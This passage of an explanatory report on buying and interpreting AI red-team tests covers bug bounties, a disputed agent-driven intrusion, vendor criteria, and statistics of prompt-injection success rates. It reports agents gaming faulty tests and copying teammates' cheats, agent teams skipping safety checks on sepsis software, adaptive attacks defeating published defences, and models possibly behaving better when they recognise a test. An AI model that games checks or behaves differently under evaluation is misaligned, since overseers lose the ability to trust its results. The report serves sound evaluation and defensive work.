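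| Bug bounty | Each accepted flaw | Attracts outsiders with varied skills | Nobody has to examine any particular part |
| Paid competition | Prizes | Produces many attempts at a set task | Contestants pursue whatever the scoring rewards |

For the sales assistant, I would be a mistake to treat these as substitutes.

A consultancy could examine the design before launch, and a platform could rerun the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. A bounty could then bring in people who think of attacks that the earlier tests did not include.

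A lack of bounty reports is weak evidence of safety, because researchers look for the flaws that the rules reward. Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026, for example, exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations and attacks that trick employees, although researchers can report jailbreaks to a separate address. Anthropic also offers $100, at its discretion, for flaws that it gets a third party to fix, which is little reward for examining its suppliers. Competitions can pay much more. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b.

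### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In a bug bounty, published rules replace a contract negotiated for one test. A dispute in October 2026 was about whether a security startup, Cathedral, had followed Anthropic's rules. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's account, in which Cathedral ran AI agents under the bounty programme and found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The route went through another company's business software and led to meeting records, salary details and Slack messages about advanced AI models.

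Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but told the Post that it reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The intrusion exposed some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with the model, the AI systems' code or the model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12-hour figure may leave out those failed attempts.

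Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some bounty rules and of not accurately disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum. Both companies had commercial reasons for their accounts, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust its security. Outsiders would need the agents' logs to settle the dispute.

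The May rules tell researchers to do only what they need to prove a flaw, and not to read communications except by accident. Opening one salary record might be enough proof. Reading Slack conversations is harder to justify, but "by accident" is hard to apply to an AI agent that chooses what to open and can read hundreds of messages before a person notices. Rules for AI testers should require software that stops the agent once it has proved access.

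Third-party software is harder to include in a test, because a company can authorise attacks on its own systems but usually can't give permission on behalf of a supplier. Real attackers ignore this boundary. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A test confined to Anthropic's own software would have missed the problem. One solution is to assume that an attacker already controls the supplier's software, give the testers the same access, and see how far they can get.

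### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

Buyers need a way to tell careful testing from testing done for show. Feffer and Sinha argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". In February 2026, OWASP published a guide for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*.

The guide has three main warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*:

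- Some vendors present stock libraries of jailbreaks as original work. Model developers have probably seen the public attacks already, so a product that resists them may still fall to a new one. Old attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't undone a repair.
- Some vendors claim one-click testing or complete coverage. Nobody can test every possible input to a language model, so the buyer should ask what the vendor leaves out.
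- Some vendors examine only the model's text. The sales assistant could reply "I can't help with that" after it has already sent the email, and a test of the text alone would count this as a success.

OWASP has separate requirements for vendors that test agents. These vendors should be able to test tool calls, memory that lasts between sessions, and messages between agents. They should also test whether an ordinary user can get an agent to use an administrator's tools. They should report how often the agent makes unsafe tool calls. They also need a safe environment for destructive actions and logs that let someone replay an attack step by step.

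The guide also says people should verify severe findings. The tools CSET examined had no explicit support for human scoring, so buyers should ask who verifies findings and how many they check. Buyers should also ask how long the vendor keeps their data and whether the vendor sends it to another company's model.

In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), the German testing firm usd raises three objections to OWASP's guide. The guide divides products into simple and advanced systems, but usd argues that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. usd also thinks the guide gives too much emphasis to automated tools and too little attention to the websites, apps and servers around the model. usd sells manual testing, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing automation. But Microsoft's FFmpeg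 case supports its argument for testing the whole system.

### Who owns the testers

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for red teaming AI products. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* reports that Promptfoo had raised $23 million and was valued at $86 million in its last funding round, in July 2025. OpenAI didn't disclose the purchase price.

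Accounts differ on how many Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo. OpenAI said that more than 25 per cent of them trusted Promptfoo's tools, which would be at least 126 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives "30-plus". The larger number may include companies where a few developers use the free version.

The purchase is part of a wider consolidation. SecurityWeek counted 13 cybersecurity deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024, though not all of these companies were testers. Cisco bought the AI-testing company Robust Intelligence in 2024, and F5, one of OWASP's Gold Sponsors, bought CalypsoAI in 2025. Both buyers sell security products, so their testers have a reason to emphasise flaws that those products can block.

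A tester owned by a model developer has a different conflict of interest. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that Promptfoo can test applications built on models from OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and Google. As Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI could now influence which attacks the tool includes and how it scores them. A small change could make one company's models look better than another's. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

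The open-source licence provides some protection. Anyone can inspect the free version's code or develop a separate copy, and its core evaluations run on the user's own computer. Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source tools and keep serving its customers. Its founders expect OpenAI's resources and research to help developers catch flaws earlier.

OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running agents. A company could then build an agent on Frontier with an OpenAI model and test it with OpenAI's tool. In its paper on external red teaming, OpenAI values independent testers because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. By that standard, the built-in test is an internal check, and a bank buying the agent should also ask for a test by an independent tester.

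## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

In the earlier test of the sales assistant, a hidden instruction reached the mail tool in 3 of 200 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counted as successful, was therefore 1.5 per cent. The manager wants to know how often attacks will succeed after launch, but the testers can only estimate this from a sample. If the 200 attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 4.3 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). But the testers sent each of 40 emails five times, so the attempts may not have been independent. If one email caused all three successes, only 1 of the 40 emails worked, and the share of emails that work in general could be as high as 13 per cent.

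A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but the rate also depends on how the testers designed the test and what they counted as a success. Emails copied from a public collection will usually succeed less often than emails written for this assistant, and some goals are harder to reach than others. An attacker allowed ten tries will succeed more often than one allowed a single try. Two judges may also disagree about whether a reply that leaks half a phone number is a success.

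### Six results from one competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents up to that time. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. In each of 44 scenarios, contestants tried to make an agent with simulated tools break a particular rule, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

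Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them again on 19 models. The competition and the rerun together produced these results:

| What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes out of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Average success of direct attacks | 5.7% |
| Average success of indirect injections | 27.1% |
| Scenarios broken with one selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
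| Scenarios broken within ten selected attacks | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Scenarios in which contestants broke each model at least once | 100% |

The averages for direct and indirect attacks are both higher than 3.4 per cent, so they presumably rest on a different way of counting or weighting attempts. The rate varied between models, from 1.47 to 6.49 per cent by Gray Swan's count. A developer could truthfully quote a rate of a few per cent for one of these models, while a competitor could truthfully say that contestants broke it in every scenario.

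### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires both rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. To check this, a reader has to know what each team counted as success, which goals it drew from, and what access, resources and number of attempts it allowed. The second is measurement validity, which requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

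A comparison of success rates is coherent only if the rates measure the same thing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this test, however many patients it enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how random the model's replies are. The other, GCG, adds a computed string of characters to the request. The published study reported success rates of 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation and 31 per cent for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

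Generation Exploitation got 392 replies to each harmful request (eight at each of 49 settings), and software picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one reply. If a single reply has just a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98 per cent of the time. The two methods' attack success rates therefore can't show which is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it generates before its final one.

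The team then tested plain requests with no jailbreak. They put 160 of them to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88 per cent on this model and many had scored below 60. The two tests didn't use identical judges, so a gap of five points means little. Still, anyone who reports the best of many tries should have to show that their method beats repeating the plain request.

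The same 160 requests also illustrate a problem with validity. Many of them aren't harmful, so a model that answers most of them may just be useful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two.

Even two coherent and valid tests can rank models differently. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that the same models ranked in a different order when attacks were spread over a conversation than when they came in a single message. A company whose assistant answers one-off enquiries from strangers should care more about the single-message result, while one whose assistant corresponds with the same people for weeks should care more about the conversation result.

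### How repeated attempts add up

If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A stranger can send the sales assistant 100 emails at almost no cost, so a 1 per cent attack success rate is much less reassuring than it sounds.

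Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's model performed on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100.

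The formula overestimates success because some goals are much harder to reach than others. Suppose attacks have a 2 per cent chance per try on half the goals and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 tries per goal the attacker has reached only about 43 per cent of the goals, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. Testers who want to know how many goals a persistent attacker can reach therefore have to make repeated attempts, because the single-try average doesn't determine it.

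In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes an evaluation in which testers used indirect injection to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each task to 80 per cent with 25 attempts.

The average also hid how much the tasks differed. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI points out that the file theft deserves attention even though it succeeded less often, because it would do far more damage. For the sales assistant, I would rather see five separate rates than one average, because a buyer needs the separate rates to weigh the risk of a leaked mailbox against that of a stray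 email.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss successful attacks and can flag failed ones as successes. The rate it reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 2 per cent of attacks on the sales assistant succeed, and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The measured success rate would be 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the 67 flagged attempts would be false alarms.

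This kind of judge can also hide an improvement. If the vendor halves the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate falls only from 6.7 to about 5.9 per cent, which makes an effective repair look minor.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them. Here they would subtract the 5 per cent false-alarm rate from the measured 6.7 per cent, then divide the remaining 1.7 by 0.85 (the difference between 90 and 5 per cent) to get the true rate of 2 per cent. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies, including some that the judge marked as failures.

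The correction is harder when the judge makes different mistakes on different products. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Yet it reports a success rate of 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. It follows that the judge catches 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on the first system, against 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A buyer would think the first system was safer, when the judge had only flagged its replies less often.

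Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar problem with real models. In that study, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. Testers can avoid the problem when ordinary code can judge the result, as it can for the sales assistant's outgoing mail.

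### What no successes in 5,000 tests would prove

Suppose a testing firm makes 5,000 independent attempts on the assistant, the judge makes no mistakes, and every attempt fails. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result, the firm looks for the value of p at which 5,000 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.06 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,700. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound. If the assistant received 20,000 hostile emails a year, up to about 12 attacks could succeed at that rate.

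The bound is valid only if the attempts were independent, and automated tests rarely are. The 5,000 runs in the previous section's example came from only 200 starting attacks. If runs based on the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, the firm has closer to 200 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 1.5 per cent.

The bound also holds only for attacks drawn from the same mix of wordings, tricks and goals as the tests. The same limit applies to a certificate like AIUC-1, which is backed by thousands of simulated attacks.

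An adaptive attacker doesn't draw from that distribution, because each try depends on how the earlier ones failed. A low success rate in random tests shows that a random attempt is unlikely to work, but it gives no information about an adaptive attacker. If one wording in ten million works on the assistant, 5,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who learns from near misses may find it in an afternoon.

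### What happens when attackers adapt

The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

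The team used automated loops like the one in the previous section, and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The defences failed in different ways:

- Some defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of these, and adaptive attacks more than 95 per cent.
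- Others train the model on examples of attacks. For one of them, the success rate went from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.
- Filters scan the text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary mail.
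- One defence runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and compares its actions. Attackers who didn't know about the dummy task succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those who knew how the defence worked succeeded 95 per cent.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. The team checked its successful attacks by hand, partly because a search optimised to score well with an automated judge can produce attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful.

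These attackers had advantages that an ordinary outsider may lack. For instance, their search against the filters used each filter's confidence score as feedback, and the team did not tightly limit computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the near-zero rates that had been presented as evidence of robustness showed only that the defenses mostly stopped a particular collection of old attacks.

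CAISI found the same pattern in the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting injection. It resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

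The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments that the red-teamers hadn't used to develop them. This partly answers the objection that real attackers can't see inside a company's product, because an attacker can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the sales assistant and practise on the copy.

### Results on newer models

Gray Swan's next large competition was about indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for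 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35 per cent. A company using the model for a task like one of those 13 would benefit little from its resistance in the other 24.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real products. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven. The team calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. That claim seems too strong, because a more skilful attacker with the same information could do better.

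Models have since improved a great deal. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in the competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In November 2026, the Google DeepMind team asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

The researchers built an attacker out of 16 AI agents in eight teams. These agents tried out prompt injections, saw how close each came to working, left notes for one another and copied from the best attempts so far. The test had 100 scenarios, each with a simple goal, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. Most of the goals were harmless in themselves, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction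 when it couldn't rely on recognizing a dangerous action.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded at least once:

| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
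| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

When weaker Gemini models ran the attack in the same comparison, they didn't break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. A tester with only those attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target, and it can become outdated when a better attacker is released, even if the product hasn't changed.

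The attacker also got better with practice. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 66 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries when it used a fixed set of strategies, and in 95 per cent when it could add each successful attack to its strategies for use in later scenarios. A calculation that assumes independent tries would not have predicted this improvement.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its Gemini models, so these results apply to the models and not to finished products. In a separate test, they left the defences on and allowed the attacker, GLM-5.3, about 25 tries. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had failed in 99 of 100 with the defences off. Two honestly measured rates for the same model can therefore differ widely, but these two don't show how much the defences helped, because the scenarios, the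 attacker and the number of tries also differed.

Developers' own figures vary in the same way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times as high. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

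Adaptive jailbreaks also still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) reports that, on two Anthropic models, fixed methods of disguising a harmful request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search got Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5 per cent of 7,826 harmful requests.

### What single tries hide about consistency

A model can also give different answers to the same input without any attacker, and an average over single tries hides this variation. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The team ran each question six times on each of 18 models, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a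 group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter consistency standard on an average of only 86 per cent of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on single tries and 63.0 per cent on consistency, which put it 6.6 and 29.4 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra.

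Some of this drop is arithmetic, since any score falls when 16 answers in a row have to be right. If Claude Opus 5.5 had made its mistakes at random, it would have scored only about 23 per cent. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only on some runs. One run is enough to find a question that a model always gets wrong, but a tester may need many runs to find one that it sometimes gets wrong.

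The exam doesn't test agents or attacks, and it doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But testers could easily borrow its scoring. If the sales assistant's three failures came from three different emails, it resisted 98.5 per cent of attempts, but it resisted only 37 of the 40 emails (92.5 per cent) every time. The lower figure is more useful to a company that expects attackers to send the same email to many of its salespeople.

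### What a fixed test suite is still good for

A fixed suite is a set of attacks that testers reuse without changes. It can't show that a product will withstand an adaptive attacker, but it is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and it works well for three other purposes.

One use of an attack success rate is catching regressions, which are old flaws that return after an update. When the vendor reruns the 200 attempts on a new model, it should check which results changed as well as the total. Suppose successes rise from 3 to 9 because eight attempts newly succeed and two newly fail. Even if the two versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so the vendor should run the suite several more times before concluding that the new model is more vulnerable.

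Fixed suites of attacks can also find obvious flaws. If attacks that have been public for a year succeed 30 per cent of the time, the product isn't ready, and it doesn't take a skilled attacker to show that. A high success rate is much stronger evidence that a product is unsafe than a low rate is that it is safe, because a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, while a failed attack shows only that the attack didn't work on that run.

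A suite can also compare versions of a model, as long as the goals, number of attempts, judge and settings stay the same. Dziemian and colleagues reran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the set includes attacks selected for succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none selected for succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro. Using only attacks developed on other models would make the comparison fairer.

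An attack success rate also depends on which models the attacks have already beaten. None of the attacks in the set that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this asymmetry. A vendor that builds its suite from attacks on a weak model may therefore see success rates of zero after it upgrades to a strong one, and should add attacks that have beaten strong models before it relies on the suite again.

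## Which risks of capable agents the tests reach and which they miss

A paid test works best on failures that testers can describe in advance and bring about within a week or two. For example, testers can try to make an assistant send private messages to a stranger on the first morning, using a hostile email. Testing whether the sales assistant puts clearing its queue ahead of answering customers is much harder, because nobody can list beforehand every action that would reveal such an aim, and the assistant might behave well throughout the test.

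The table sorts seven risks by whether testers can specify the failure and whether a short outside test can trigger it. It assumes testers can use the product and see its permissions but can't examine how the developer trained the model.

| Risk | Can testers specify the failure in advance? | Can a short outside test trigger it? | What else helps to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Attackers who adapt to the defences |
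| Data leakage | Mostly | Usually | Logs of what left the system |
| Excessive permissions | Yes, once someone defines the task | It doesn't need to | A review of every tool and permission |
| Cascading errors | Partly | Only with all the connected agents running | Faults planted in one agent |
| Cheating on tasks | Known cheats only | Often, if the task tempts the agent | Tests that show the agent its teammates' work |
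| Behaviour that changes under testing | Yes, as a difference between tests and real use | Not reliably | Records of real use |
| Misaligned aims | Rarely | Not reliably | Long access to training records, logs and internal use |

The evidence is strongest for prompt injection, because contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition broke all 22 models within weeks. Testers can look for leaks similarly, by planting an invented customer record and trying to extract it. A leak is harder to specify when no single message contains a secret, as when the assistant's replies to five enquiries together reveal which two companies are about to merge.

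Excessive permissions are a flaw even if the assistant never misuses them, so a reviewer can find them without getting the assistant to misbehave, as in the earlier permission review of the sales assistant.

Testers need more of the real system to test for cascading errors. In the earlier example, where a wrong price spreads from the sales assistant to two other agents, a tester could plant the price and start the cascade in minutes, but only if the client supplies working copies of all three agents. If the agents belong to different companies, one client can't authorise the test alone.

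### Cheating that spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

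When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Software marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions that explained how code got accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it.

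Ninety-four per cent of agents cheated after seeing in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When no label showed whether the cheat had been accepted, one warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But in an experiment where the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

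Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison may overstate how much cheating spread between neighbours, because some problems could have made cheating easier for both an agent and its neighbours. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause, since Vaid chose what each agent saw.

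The effect was also less lasting than the headline numbers suggest. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent versus 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

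About four-fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer shouldn't assume that one developer's models are immune.

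All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The acceptance sentence also gave agents some reason to think that passing the tests was what mattered, although the rule against cheating was explicit. A company could easily create the same conditions by accident. For example, several sales assistants might share a log while a dashboard counts any enquiry marked "resolved" as a success. One assistant closes a difficult enquiry without answering it, the dashboard shows a success, and the others read the log.

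On Vaid's problems, gpt-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time with no cheat in the record and 86 per cent of the time after seeing one. A test that left out the cheat would have measured only the lower rate. Adding a cheat to the record takes little work, so a short test can reach this risk if the testers know what kind of cheat to look for. Recognising it still takes care, because Vaid's first automatic detector was right about only 78 per cent of the submissions it flagged, even though the experiment was designed to produce the cheat it was looking for.

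### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

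The goals conflicted by design, so the agents had to choose which one they would fail to meet. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and an agent had to catch 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

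The models ranked differently on a second task, so these results don't show that more capable models make worse teams in general. When the agents built a news recommender and had to keep misinformation out of it, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or from a test of the same team on another job.

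Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank by 84 per cent.

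That figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers had another model label the agents' behaviour and gave it the outcome of each run beforehand. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced which behaviours it labelled. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

The researchers' changes to the teams provide better evidence for diffusion of responsibility. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to edit any file, helped with most models. Combining this safety lead with a safety specification written by the manager helped most reliably.

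The study covers only Claude models and uses the single agent's choice as its standard. The teams' software was less safe but also cheaper to run, so a hospital that couldn't exceed its budget might judge the results differently. For testers, the important finding is that sick patients could go untreated without anyone on the team being fooled or malicious. A test that checked each coder's module against its instructions could have passed all eight modules.

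### When a model recognises a test

Behaviour that changes under testing is hard to measure because the test causes the change. If every customer in a database has an invented name, for example, a model might infer that it is being tested and act more carefully than it would in deployment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, raised this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect, since the model might have recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

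Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Both organisations treat this awareness as a reason to trust good results less, though neither's statement measures how often recognising a test changes what a model does.

The effect on a test score can be large. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

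measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × failure rate in real use

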